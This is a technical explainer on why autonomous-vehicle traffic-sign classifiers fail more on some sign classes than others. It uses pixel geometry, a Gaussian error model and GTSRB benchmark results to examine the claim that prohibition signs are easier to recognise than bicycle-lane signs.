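# Traffic-sign recognition failures in autonomous vehicles: why some sign classes are harder than others

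## How a vehicle reads a traffic sign

Traffic-sign recognition is the technology a vehicle uses to find road signs in camera images and identify the rule or warning on each one. Driver-assistance systems use it to show the current speed limit on the dashboard, and automated vehicles need it to obey the rules of an unfamiliar road. The Opel Insignia, launched in 2008, had one of the first production versions, which recognized speed limits and overtaking bans. Researchers now work with far more classes of sign. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled over a million images from many countries, covering 454 classes.

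A *sign class* is one specific sign that a system must tell apart from all others, such as "no overtaking". A *sign group* is a set of classes that share an outer design. Prohibition signs are one group, and in most of Europe they are red-bordered circles.

### From camera to decision

Take a 50 km/h speed-limit sign, 0.60 m across, and a car approaching it at 60 km/h. A camera behind the windscreen takes perhaps thirty images a second. The width of the sign in each image follows from simple geometry:

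width in pixels = f × W / Z

Here W is the real width of the sign, Z is its distance, and f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. For an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, f is about 1,660. The sign is then 10 pixels wide at 100 m, 20 pixels at 50 m and 40 pixels at 25 m. The car goes from 100 m to 25 m away in 4.5 seconds, and the camera takes about 135 images of the sign in that time. The sign is less than 20 pixels wide in two thirds of them. A series of images of one physical sign is called a *track*.

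The first step is *detection*, finding where the signs are in an image. A detector returns a rectangle around each candidate, with a score. It can miss a sign or put a rectangle around something else. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) lists advertisements, banners and billboards among the objects that can be mistaken for signs, and its human annotators had a special tag for car stickers and reflections.

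The software then cuts out the rectangle, rescales it to a fixed size and passes it on for *classification*, which determines the sign's class. Ertler and colleagues trained one network to detect signs and a second to classify them, following earlier work in which separating the tasks raised accuracy. Other systems do both in a single network. Either way, detection and classification can fail separately, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other. For instance, *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an object miss ratio of 0.49% over 221,068 test sequences, from a dataset covering more than 60 countries. That is impressive, but it comes from the developers' own data, and a miss ratio doesn't measure how often the system found a sign and mislabeled it.

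Next the software combines the results along the track. It can average the class scores or take a vote among the images, giving larger ones more weight. This removes errors that occur in only some images, but not errors that persist. If mud covers part of the number, the software may misread all 135 images in the same way. The software also has to work out which rectangles in successive images belong to the same sign, which is hard because the sign appears to grow slowly at first and then very fast. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* describes a tracker built to handle this growth. The system also uses a laser scanner (LiDAR) to detect the signs' reflective surfaces, and it estimates how much of each sign is hidden, how readable it is and whether it applies to the road the car is on. For example, a speed limit for an exit lane does not apply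 to a car that stays on the motorway.

A production system may then compare its reading with map data. A stored speed limit can fill in for a sign that the camera missed, and it helps in the many countries where a town-name sign sets the urban limit without showing a number. At roadworks, the map may be out of date and the camera right, so developers must decide when to trust each source. Recognised signs can also add to the map, as in a road trial where Zhao and colleagues used them to add rules and their locations.

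In the last step, the vehicle displays an icon on the dashboard, issues a warning, or sets a new target speed. Intelligent speed assistance, which EU rules require in new cars, relies on this step.

### What a classifier outputs

A classifier works from a fixed list of classes and computes one score for each. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

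p(class k) = exp(score k) / sum of exp(score j) over all classes j

If a network gives three classes scores of 4, 3 and 0, the softmax function converts them to 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the system outputs the first class. A network can give 0.99 to a wrong answer, even though these numbers look like probabilities. If a sign belongs to none of the classes, the system still assigns it one of them, unless the developers have added a way to reject unknown signs.

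Just before it computes the scores, the network has reduced the crop to a list of numbers, often several hundred. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a *feature space*, where similar images lie close together. Training pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and the last layer divides the space into one region per class. Within-class spread measures how widely the images of one class scatter, and between-class distance measures how far apart the centres of two classes lie. The usual European "no overtaking" sign shows two cars side by side, and the version for goods vehicles replaces one car with a lorry. If blur makes that car look more like a lorry, the image's point moves and may cross into the region for the goods-vehicle sign.

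Researchers count the resulting errors in a *confusion matrix*, which usually has a row for each true class and a column for each label the classifier gave. The figures below are invented.

| True class | Labelled "no overtaking" | Labelled "no overtaking by goods vehicles" | Labelled "cycle track" | Images | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overtaking | 180 | 19 | 1 | 200 | 90% |
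| No overtaking by goods vehicles | 12 | 87 | 1 | 100 | 87% |
| Cycle track | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 90% |

The diagonal cells count the correct answers. Every other cell counts a *confusion*, an error in which the classifier labels a sign of class A as class B. *Per-class accuracy* is the diagonal cell divided by the row total. Each column shows how often a label was correct when the classifier output it. For example, the classifier output "no overtaking by goods vehicles" 108 times and was right 87 times, or 81%.

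Two features of this small table also appear in real ones. First, the cycle-track figure rests on 20 images, so one more error would lower it by five percentage points. Second, 31 of the 35 errors are swaps between the two overtaking signs. The classifier labelled 298 of the 300 prohibition-sign images (over 99%) as some prohibition sign, but it picked the right one for only 267 (89%). Anyone who reports that a system "recognises prohibition signs" has to specify which percentage they mean.

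### How sign designs carry meaning

Most European signs follow the Vienna Convention, formally the *Convention On Road Signs And Signals* (1968) of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The treaty has 75 parties, according to the United Nations' status list, *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*. It assigns each group of signs its own shape and colours, with symbols preferred to words. A sign's shape and colours therefore identify its group, and the *pictogram*, the symbol inside the border, identifies its class.

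Prohibition signs are circles with a wide red border, a white or yellow background and black or dark blue symbols, except that parking bans have a blue background. Speed limit signs are prohibition signs with a number instead of a symbol. Mandatory signs, which order road users to do something, are normally blue circles with white symbols. Warning signs are either triangles with a red border or yellow diamonds with a thin dark border.

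The United States never joined this system. Its national manual, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, puts most regulatory signs on white rectangles, and many of them consist of words. A speed limit sign is an upright rectangle with "SPEED LIMIT" above the number, and an overtaking ban can read "DO NOT PASS". Some prohibitions use a red ring with a bar, but on a white panel. The octagonal stop sign and triangular yield sign have their own outlines, and warnings are yellow diamonds. The outlines of the other regulatory signs narrow the choice much less than a red ring does in Europe, so the classifier depends more on the text and symbols inside.

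### Bicycle signs and bicycle markings

The bicycle pictogram appears in several groups of signs. Under the convention, a bicycle in a red-bordered circle means "no entry for cycles", and a white bicycle on a blue disc marks a compulsory cycle track. Other blue discs show a bicycle and a pedestrian, side by side if each has a separate half of the path and one above the other if they share it. UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to Annex 1 and 3* (2021), an expert draft of the sign catalogue, also has a bicycle on the sign that warns of cyclists entering or crossing, and it allows a mirror image. The meaning varies in the same way on American signs, which show a bicycle under a red ring and bar, on a yellow diamond, and, for a bicycle lane, on a white rectangle with the words "BIKE LANE".

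As amended in 1995, the convention also allowed two countries to use nearly the same picture for opposite rules. A country could omit the red bar from signs that exclude one type of vehicle, so its "no entry for cycles" sign would show a black bicycle inside a red ring. Another country could draw its mandatory signs in white with a red rim and black symbols, so its "compulsory cycle track" sign would also show a black bicycle inside a red ring.

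New amendments to the Vienna Convention drop that option, the red-rimmed mandatory sign common in Latin America, in favour of the blue disc, according to *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a summary on the forum of the mapping project OpenStreetMap. One contributor there supposes, without citing a source, that the change was made to suit sign-reading cars. The United Nations depositary notice *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026) sets 12 November 2026 as the starting date for every party except Chile and the Netherlands. Countries then have 15 years to replace old signs, so cameras could have to recognise both old and new signs until 2041.

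The amended treaty also distinguishes cycle lanes from cycle tracks. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake verkeerstekens (met Bijlagen)* (2026), the Dutch government's publication of the new English text, defines a cycle lane as a part of a carriageway separated from the rest by longitudinal road markings. A cycle track is a separate road or part of a road, with a physical division and an upright sign. From here on, *bicycle-lane sign* means an upright sign for either a lane or a track, and *bicycle marking* means a bicycle symbol painted on the road.

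Reading a road marking is a different task from reading an upright sign. An upright sign faces the driver, but a marking lies almost edge-on to the camera. With the camera described above, mounted 1.4 m over the road, a painted bicycle 1 m wide and 2 m long appears about 80 pixels wide and 11 pixels high at a distance of 20 m. Traffic also wears markings down, and the car ahead may cover them. A different part of the software often handles them, together with lane lines and arrows. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly limits sign recognition to vertical signs. Overlooking a painted bicycle is a marking error and doesn't show how well the car reads the blue disc beside the road.

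### What changes the look of a sign

*Visual variation* is any change in how the same sign looks in the image. When researchers add it artificially, at a severity they choose, it goes by the name of *corruption*. The main kinds, and their effects, are these:

| Source of variation | Effect on the image |
|---|---|
| Distance | Fewer pixels on the sign; thin strokes merge or vanish |
| Motion of the car, vibration | Edges smear along the direction of movement |
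| Darkness | Less contrast, more random speckle, weaker colour |
| Low sun, headlights, reflections | Overexposed patches without detail, or a dark sign against a bright sky |
| Fog, rain, snow | Contrast falls; drops on the windscreen distort, and snow covers parts of the sign |
| Viewing angle | Circles become ellipses and pictograms narrow |
| Branches, vehicles, poles | Part of the sign is missing |
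| Fading, dirt, stickers, bent panels | Colours shift, and strokes disappear or appear |
| National design, electronic display | The same rule has a different drawing, typeface or colour scheme |

When a car travels at 60 km/h and a sign stands 4 m to one side and 25 m ahead, the image of the sign moves sideways at nearly 180 pixels a second. In daylight, an exposure of a hundredth of a second smears it by about 2 pixels. At dusk, the exposure may last a thirtieth of a second, smearing the 40-pixel-wide sign by 6 pixels.

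National design, unlike the other rows, is a choice, and it affects how researchers count classes. Ertler and colleagues put signs with the same meaning and a similar appearance into one class, but made separate classes when the drawings clearly differed. A dataset that merges such drawings has fewer classes with more variation inside each. The convention lets electronic signs replace dark symbols on a light background with light symbols on a dark one, but any red border must stay red.

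Researchers still report these difficulties despite progress. In 2019, Ertler and colleagues listed poor light, damage, partial obstruction, small size and small differences between classes. Seven years later, *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* lists similar-looking classes, regional differences, rare signs, partial obstruction and bad weather as limits of standard detection and recognition systems.

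### The claim about prohibition and bicycle-lane signs

A common claim is that vehicles recognise prohibition signs more reliably than bicycle-lane signs because prohibition signs are simpler. This seems plausible, since a red ring stands out, while a bicycle symbol is made up of many thin lines.

A sign can be "simple" because it has a bold outline, a plain pictogram, no look-alikes or content that never varies, and it can have one of these properties without the others. A speed limit sign has a bold red ring but may differ from another speed limit sign by only one digit. "No entry for cycles" is a prohibition sign that contains the supposedly difficult bicycle. The European cycle-track sign is a plain blue disc with a single symbol, which is hard to call complicated next to an American panel with a symbol and two words. Comparing prohibition signs with bicycle-lane signs also sets dozens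 of classes against a handful, and it leaves open whether the vehicle fails to find the bicycle-lane sign or finds it and mislabels it.

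## Why fine detail and similar neighbours should cause errors

A classifier can mislabel a sign because the image lacks the details that identify it, or because another sign looks almost the same. We can use optics to predict when details disappear and simple statistics to predict how often look-alikes should cause errors, then test these predictions with photographs and road tests.

### Five meanings of "simple"

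A classifier can identify a stop sign from its distinctive octagonal shape alone. A red ring is just as prominent, but dozens of prohibition signs have one, so the ring alone is not enough to identify the sign.

A pictogram may be coarse enough that people or software can still recognise it without its fine lines. Schieber, in *Using the "Blur Tolerance" Technique to Predict and Optimize the Legibility Distance*, measured this in human readers. He blurred eight American symbol signs until they were unrecognisable, then sharpened them in 20 steps until each of 12 observers could report the critical details. Some signs needed only 3 cycles per image (light-dark alternations across the picture), and others needed 13. Signs that needed fewer cycles were also legible from farther away (a correlation of -0.73, from very few signs). The American crossroad sign, a plain cross, needed few cycles and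 was legible from far away.

Designers can make pictograms coarser. *The visibility of symbolic highway signs can be increased among drivers of all ages* (Kline and Fuchs, 1993) used blur to redesign symbols, and drivers could identify the new versions from farther away than the standard ones. The Federal Highway Administration's *Improvements In Symbol Sign Design To Aid Older Drivers* (1995) recommends very few details, wide gaps between elements and solid figures instead of outlines. A bicycle is harder to draw this way than a lorry because it consists of thin tubes and two rings.

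A class can also be simple because its images vary little (low within-class spread). Optional bars, different typefaces and electronic versions of a sign all increase the spread.

The other two meanings depend on the rest of the catalogue. A class may lie far from its nearest rival in feature space, or it may have few close rivals. *DAFA* (2024), a paper on why image classifiers treat classes unequally, used the same cat images in two five-class tasks. Cats were the hardest class when the other four were animals, and the easiest when the other four were objects. *Morse Code Datasets for Machine Learning* (2018) measures closeness to other classes separately from the number of close pairs, and finds that accuracy falls as the number of close pairs rises.

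The table applies the five meanings to three European signs, judging from the drawings alone.

| Meaning of "simple" | 30 km/h limit | No entry for cycles | Compulsory cycle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive outer shape | No, many signs have the red ring | No, many signs have the red ring | No, other mandatory signs are blue discs |
| Coarse pictogram | Yes, two thick digits | No, thin lines | No, thin lines |
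| Low within-class spread | Partly; typefaces and electronic versions differ | Partly; some countries add a red bar | Partly; bicycle drawings differ |
| Large between-class distance | No, one digit separates it from 80 | Not if the list includes moped or motorcycle bans | Not if the list includes shared paths |
| Few close neighbours | No, seven other limits from 20 to 90 | Depends on how many vehicle bans the list has | Probably |

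The speed limit has the boldest pictogram of the three and also the most neighbours.

### How many pixels a thin line gets

The earlier width formula also applies to the parts of a sign. For example, a camera might have a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a little longer than before, and view a sign 0.60 m wide. The border might be one-tenth as wide as the sign (6 cm), and the lines of a bicycle frame one-fortieth as wide (1.5 cm).

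| Distance | Whole sign | Border | Bicycle-frame line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 pixels | 2 pixels | 0.5 pixel |
| 30 m | 40 pixels | 4 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 15 m | 80 pixels | 8 pixels | 2 pixels |

A pixel records the average light over its small patch of the scene, so a black line half a pixel wide on a white background darkens one pixel by half, or two adjacent pixels by a quarter each. The line leaves a faint grey trace, but its width and exact position are lost, and two lines that fall in the same pixel become one.

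To record a pattern of dark and light stripes, a camera needs at least two pixels for each cycle of one dark and one light stripe. This is the sampling limit. If the frame lines and the gaps between them are both 1.5 cm wide, a cycle takes up one pixel at 60 m, so every pixel averages a full cycle and the pattern turns into uniform grey. At 30 m a cycle takes up two pixels, exactly the limit. The camera then records the stripes perfectly if they line up with the pixels, but records grey if they are half a pixel out. At 15 m a cycle takes up four pixels, and the stripes remain visible however they line up.

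Real cameras do worse than this. The lens blurs the image slightly, and most colour sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, so software has to estimate the other two from the pixels around it. *Detection of the Group of Traffic Signs with Central Slice Theorem* (2019) tested a method on real photographs that included the sign for the end of all restrictions, which has five thin parallel lines. It reports that the lines had merged into one in images 20 pixels wide. With that camera, 20 pixels corresponded to about 25 m instead of 60 m. Results therefore carry over roughly from one camera to another when given in pixels, but not in metres.

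Schieber's thresholds convert to pixels in the same way, so 3 cycles require at least 6 pixels and 13 cycles require at least 26. If the blurred picture is the whole sign, the sign is that wide in the illustrative camera's image at 200 m and 46 m respectively. These distances are best cases, and they are based on thresholds for human vision.

Older research on night-vision equipment suggests that observers need more resolution to identify a target more specifically. In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, published the resolutions at which observers succeeded half the time at different tasks. They needed about one pair of dark and light lines across a target to detect it, four to tell a person from a car, and 6.4 to tell a man from a woman. At two pixels per pair, that is 2, 8 and 13 pixels. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, warn that the criteria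 do not accurately reflect current research, and later models allow for weather and the content of the scene. The numbers should not be applied to neural networks, but the order probably holds for signs too, with a sign's group becoming recognisable at a lower resolution than its class.

Getting closer to a sign does not always help, because the software resizes each crop to a fixed input size. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a competition on German signs whose winning system resized every sign to 48 by 48 pixels. At that size, a line one-fortieth of the sign's width covers 1.2 pixels, however close the car is. Enlarging a 20-pixel crop to 48 pixels doesn't restore lost lines, so larger inputs help only with nearby signs. All the recent networks that Zhao and colleagues tested were less accurate on crops below 30 by 30 pixels.

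Losing a line does not always cause an error. If the bicycle takes up 60% of the sign's width, it is 12 pixels long at 60 m, and each wheel is nearly 5 pixels across. The frame is lost, but the wheels remain as two round blobs side by side, which look nothing like a pedestrian but may look a lot like a moped. Fine detail matters when a neighbouring class differs only in that detail, so the effect of blur depends on the other signs in the catalogue as well as on the drawing itself.

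A bold border can even make a sign harder to read. Schieber notes that a border close to a symbol's critical details shortens the distance at which people can read the symbol and makes it less tolerant of blur. In the example above, the red ring leaves only 48 cm of the 60 cm for the pictogram, whereas a plain blue disc leaves nearly all of it. The ring helps a classifier recognise that a sign is a prohibition, but it may make it harder to tell which prohibition it is.

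### Distance and spread

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that their images form two round clouds in feature space. Each cloud follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation s in every direction, and the centres are a distance d apart. The best possible classifier puts its boundary halfway between them. It makes an error when visual variation carries an image more than d/2 towards the wrong centre; sideways movement has no effect. The probability of that is:

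error = Q(d / 2s)

Q(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than x standard deviations above the mean. Communications engineers use this formula to calculate how often a receiver mistakes one noisy signal for another, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance of small signal sets* derives it.

The rows compare an easy pair of classes (d/2s = 3) with a hard pair (d/2s = 2) as visual variation increases the spread of both.

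| Spread | Error, easy pair | Error, hard pair | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.1 | 17 |
| 1.5 s | 2.3% | 9.1% | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 s | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 s | 22.7% | 30.9% | 8.2 | 1.4 |

In good images the hard pair fails 17 times as often as the easy pair, but a test with 200 images per class would hardly reveal this, because the expected numbers of errors are only 4.6 and 0.3. Doubling the spread widens the gap to 9.2 percentage points but reduces the ratio to 2.4. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data about whether bad conditions make the inequality worse, depending on whether they compare differences or ratios.

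The gap peaks at 9.7 points, when the spread is about 2.5 times its original value, and then narrows as both pairs' error rates approach 50%, the same as guessing at random.

Only the ratio of d to s matters, so halving the distance has the same effect as doubling the spread. Blur probably both scatters the images within each class and pulls the class centres together by removing differences between classes.

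Researchers can measure this ratio in a real network in several ways. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) divides the variance within classes by the distance between their centres. In the idealised end state of training, this quantity tends to zero on the training images. It can therefore be low even for a network that will still make errors, so it has to be measured on images the network has not seen. Another measure, in the survey *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018), uses distances between individual images instead of class centres. It sums the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour of the same class, then divides by the corresponding sum for nearest neighbours of other classes. A low value indicates an easy problem. This measure suits classes that form several clumps, such as a sign with two national designs, because an image only needs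 to be close to another in its own clump.

Some evidence suggests that a formula of this type works in practice. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) studied how well a trained image network can separate two new kinds of object after a few examples of each. The errors closely followed the tail of the normal curve, but the quantity inside Q was more complicated than d/2s because it included the relative sizes of the two clouds, the number of directions in which they spread, and whether they spread towards each other. As the number of examples grows, their expression reduces to d/2s, with s measured along the line between the centres.

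That last condition matters for look-alikes such as the two overtaking signs. A change in brightness may move an image far in feature space without bringing it closer to the other class, while a smear that makes a car on the sign look longer may move the image only slightly but directly towards that class.

### Several neighbours

Most signs have more than one rival. The probability of an error cannot be greater than the sum of the separate probabilities for each neighbour:

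error ≤ Q(d₁ / 2s) + Q(d₂ / 2s) + Q(d₃ / 2s) + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances to the other classes. Q falls so steeply with distance that the closest classes contribute most of the total. With one neighbour at d/2s = 2, the error is 2.3%. A second neighbour at 3 adds at most 0.13 points, but four neighbours at 2 raise the limit to 9.1%. MIT OpenCourseWare therefore estimates the error by multiplying the number of nearest neighbours by the error for one of them. This works if the remaining classes are much farther away and there are not too many of them.

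Adding up the error rates for each neighbour becomes less accurate in bad conditions. If the spread doubles, four neighbours whose boundaries were 2 standard deviations away are now only 1 away, and the sum comes to 63%. The true error rate is lower, because one badly distorted image can cross several boundaries at once and the sum counts each crossing. If the four neighbours lie in perpendicular directions, the true rate is 50%. In the original conditions, the sum was 9.1% and the true rate was 8.8%.

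Similar neighbours could make a plain-looking speed limit sign harder to recognise than a cycle-track sign. The limits from 20 to 90 km/h share a ring and a final zero, so each has seven neighbours that differ in one digit. Some are closer than others, since a 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 7. A cycle-track sign may have only two or three neighbours, the signs for pedestrians and for shared paths. Developers can reduce that number by merging all the shared-path signs into one class.

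### Where the model is unrealistic

In practice, some classes are more common than others. If one class is 20 times as common in training as its neighbour, and d/2s is 2, the boundary that minimises total errors moves towards the rare class. The error rate for the common class falls from 2.3% to 0.3%, while that for the rare class rises to 10.5%. Rare signs can therefore be misclassified often even if they are simple and easy to see. In the German competition, a simple linear classifier often labelled other round signs as speed limits, which Stallkamp and colleagues attribute to speed limits making up a third of the images. Any comparison between common prohibition signs and rarer bicycle signs has to account for this difference in frequency.

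The curve is also least likely to match real images in its tails, which determine the 0.13% error. Suppose that mud or glare makes 1% of all images unreadable and the classifier guesses between the two classes. Both error rates then rise by about half a percentage point, to 0.6% for the easy pair and 2.8% for the hard pair, and the ratio between them drops from 17 to about 4. For the easiest signs, rare problems like these may cause most of the errors.

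The spread, s, also differs between classes. Blur that barely changes a thick arrow can greatly change a bicycle symbol, so doubling s for every class is a simplification. Training also changes the geometry because the network learns to ignore some kinds of variation, and a classifier may rely on an easy cue that the sign's designers never intended. The model should therefore be better at predicting which classes fail than how often they fail.

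### Predictions

Most errors should stay within a sign group, because a sign's closest neighbours are usually in its own group. Stallkamp and colleagues described each image by the directions of its edges, then plotted the two combinations of these features that varied most. Even this crude summary separated the main shapes. Similarly, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), a study of everyday images, reports almost no confusions between broad categories. A fair test of this prediction has to allow for the size of the group. In a list of 43 classes that includes eight speed limits, a misread speed limit would be mistaken for another speed limit one time in six by chance.

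As resolution falls, classes with fine detail should fail first if other classes have a similar coarse shape. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, saw a comparable effect when they added noise and blur to handwritten digits. A 1 was easier to identify than a 3, which noise could turn into an 8. The prediction would be wrong if bicycle signs and signs with solid silhouettes lost accuracy at the same rate when both had equally similar neighbours and the same number of training images. It applies only to lost resolution, since faded colours should do more damage to classes that depend on colour, however coarse their pictograms are.

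The gap in error rates between easy and hard classes should widen as conditions get worse, then narrow once the classifier is close to guessing. The ratio of the hard classes' error rate to the easy classes' should shrink throughout. Researchers need results for each class at several levels of severity to check this, because a single average over all conditions could hide the pattern. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) provides such results for five levels of corruption.

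An unfamiliar design can make a normally easy sign class harder to recognise than a normally hard one. Images of a national version that was missing from the training set cluster around a different centre. If that centre lies a distance m closer to the boundary, the error becomes Q((d/2 − m) / s). For the easy class, where d/(2s) = 3, a shift of twice the spread (m = 2s) raises the error from 0.13% to 15.9%, far above the 2.3% for the hard class in its familiar design. A boldly drawn prohibition sign from a new country could then be harder to read than a bicycle sign in a familiar design.

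## Errors by sign group in benchmark photographs

Stallkamp and colleagues' 2012 paper describes a competition based on the photographs in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). It gives separate results for six groups of signs, for four classifiers and for people. The scores are too old to show what software can do now, but they still allow a first check of the predictions that most errors are confusions between signs in the same group and that signs with fine detail or close look-alikes cause most of the errors.

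### How the researchers built the benchmark

The researchers recorded about ten hours of daylight video on various types of German road in March, October and November 2010, at 25 images a second. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, grouping the images of each sign into a track. They then dropped every track with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine tracks. From each longer track they kept 30 evenly spaced images, because a car that passes a sign slowly produces many nearly identical ones. Otherwise, signs found where traffic is slow, such as stop signs and low speed limits, would have taken up too much of the dataset.

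The benchmark contains 51,840 images in 43 classes, taken from just over 1,700 physical signs. The smallest signs measure 15 by 15 pixels and the largest 222 by 193. The researchers cropped each image to the sign and a margin of at least 5 pixels, so the benchmark tests classification, not detection. They set aside a quarter of the images, 12,630, as the test set. They kept all images of the same physical sign on one side of the split, so no classifier could score well by recognizing a particular sign from training. They also shuffled the test images so that contestants couldn't combine successive images of the same sign, as a car would.

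Thirty-two people each classified about 400 of the test images, giving one human answer for every image. Because some people may have received harder images than others, the researchers then gave eight people the same 500 images and had the best performer classify the whole test set over several sessions. The screen showed every image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast.

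The winning entry, from the Swiss research institute IDSIA, was a committee of 25 convolutional neural networks, which learn small filters and slide them across the image. Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun entered a single "multi-scale" network, whose last layer received both local details and features of the whole sign. Another team entered a random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote. For comparison, the organisers added a simple linear classifier, which assumes that the images of every class scatter around their centre in the same way.

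The committee classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best person and 98.84% for the average person. The multi-scale network reached 98.31%, the random forest 96.14% and the linear classifier 95.68%.

### Results for the six groups

| Group | Classes | Committee | Best person | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions other than speed limits | 4 | 99.93% | 99.87% | 96.80% |
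| Mandatory signs | 8 | 99.89% | 100.00% | 97.18% |
| Derestriction signs | 4 | 99.72% | 98.89% | 85.83% |
| Speed limits | 8 | 99.47% | 98.32% | 95.37% |
| Unique shapes | 4 | 99.22% | 100.00% | 98.63% |
| Warnings | 15 | 99.07% | 99.21% | 93.73% |
| All signs | 43 | 99.46% | 99.22% | 95.68% |

Derestriction signs end an earlier restriction. The "unique" group consists of the stop, give-way, priority-road and no-entry signs.

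Most misread speed-limit and warning signs were mistaken for another sign in the same group. Stallkamp and colleagues found this pattern for people and for every classifier except the multi-scale network. They conclude that the classifiers matched the general shape but failed to tell the numbers or icons apart. They say "mostly" and give no count, but any majority is well above chance. If wrong labels were assigned at random, a misread warning would get another warning's label one time in three, because 14 of the 42 wrong labels are warnings, and a misread speed limit would get another speed limit's label one time in six.

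The researchers' plot of edge-direction features, which separated the main shapes, helps explain this. The diamond-shaped priority signs lay between the upward-pointing and downward-pointing triangles, which makes sense because a diamond has the slanted upper edges of the first and the slanted lower edges of the second. The outline has the longest edges on a sign, so it largely determines where an image lands in the plot, and two warnings that differ only in their icons land close together. However, the researchers designed these features by hand, so a trained network's feature space may look different.

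Confusions between warning signs often involved icons with a similar coarse shape. People and software mistook the general danger sign and the traffic-light sign for each other; the exclamation mark and the traffic light are both upright columns. They also confused the sign for a series of bends with the one for crossing deer, because both icons spread dark pixels along a diagonal. In a small image, only a dark diagonal smudge remains. These errors fit the prediction that losing fine detail causes confusion when another class has the same coarse shape.

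Speed-limit signs made up only a third of the images but accounted for over 70% of the best-performing person's errors, even though they have the same red ring as other prohibition signs and bolder content than many of them. This person made no mistakes on images more than 45 pixels across, so the speed-limit errors came from small images in which one digit could be mistaken for another.

For the committee, however, speed limits were of average difficulty, since they caused about a third of its errors and made up the same share of the images. One possible reason is that speed limits were also a third of its training images, whereas people who have seen thousands of clear speed limit signs have had little reason to learn to recognize a 30 that is only 20 pixels wide.

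Nearly every method classified mandatory signs well, which Stallkamp and colleagues attribute to the signs' less detailed content. All eight classes in the benchmark show white arrows on a blue disc. Several are mirror images, such as "keep left" and "keep right", but reversing the arrow changes a large part of the picture.

The gap between the groups also depends on the classifier. The error rate on warnings was about 14 or 15 times that on other prohibitions for the committee and the multi-scale network, nine times for the random forest and twice for the linear classifier. In percentage points, the gap was smaller for the committee (0.9) than for the random forest (7.1). The relative gap was largest for the most accurate systems, as the distance-and-spread formula predicts. However, replacing a good classifier with a poor one isn't the same as making the images worse.

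### Signs that do not fit the pattern

The priority-road sign, a yellow and white diamond, hurt the committee's accuracy most, although people had no trouble with it. Overexposure had washed out most of the yellow centre in some images of one physical sign. The committee misread about half of the images of that sign, and these accounted for more than 15% of all its errors. No other sign in the benchmark has a priority-road sign's outline, but the outline evidently wasn't enough for the committee to recognise the sign reliably without its colour.

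Sermanet and LeCun's multi-scale network classified 97.18% of the mandatory signs correctly, below its average of 98.31%. The network discarded colour, so blue discs became grey, which may have contributed to the errors. The loss of colour can't be the whole explanation, because the random forest used edge directions, which don't record hue either, and it classified 99.27% of the mandatory signs correctly.

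The multi-scale network (94.44%), the random forest (87.50%) and the linear classifier all had their lowest accuracy on derestriction signs. These signs may be harder because they are by far the rarest group, with about 3% of the images, or because they are grey and white with diagonal bars instead of a strong colour. It is unclear from the results which explanation is right, or whether both are. The committee classified the group well, so the signs were readable in nearly all the photographs.

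The two overtaking bans are a different kind of exception. The committee made only one error in the entire "other prohibitions" group, although these bans make up half its classes and differ from each other only in one of the vehicles shown. Similar signs apparently cause few errors if the difference between them is large enough for the classifier to see and it has had enough examples to learn from. The difference between a lorry and a car takes up more of the sign than the difference between a 3 and an 8.

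### Prohibition signs and bicycles in the benchmark

The committee's 99.93% is only limited evidence that prohibition signs are easy, because it covers just four classes: the two overtaking bans, the ban on goods vehicles and the ban on all vehicles, which is an empty red ring. The benchmark has no signs banning cycling, pedestrians or turning.

Whether prohibition signs appear easy depends on whether they include speed limits, which are prohibition signs too. Adding speed limits to the other four classes lowers the committee's accuracy on prohibition signs to 99.59%, below its 99.89% on mandatory signs. On the same combined group, the best person scored 98.73%, compared with 100% on mandatory signs. The random forest and the linear classifier also did better on mandatory signs, and only the multi-scale network did worse. The combined group excludes the no-entry sign because the study classes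 it as a unique shape.

None of the benchmark's 43 classes is a bicycle-lane sign, and a bicycle appears only on the triangular warning sign for cyclists. A European cycle-track sign would belong with the mandatory signs, but that group's high scores come from thick arrows and don't show how well a thin-lined bicycle on the same blue disc would be recognized. The benchmark therefore can neither support nor refute the claim that bicycle-lane signs are harder.

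### Few errors and few signs

Stallkamp and colleagues do not give the size of each group. The sizes in the next table reproduce all their percentages and can be used to convert those percentages into numbers of errors.

| Group | Test images | Physical signs | Committee errors | Best person's errors | Multi-scale network errors | Linear classifier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other prohibitions | 1,500 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 48 |
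| Mandatory | 1,770 | 59 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Derestriction | 360 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 51 |
| Speed limits | 4,170 | 139 | 22 | 70 | 58 | 193 |
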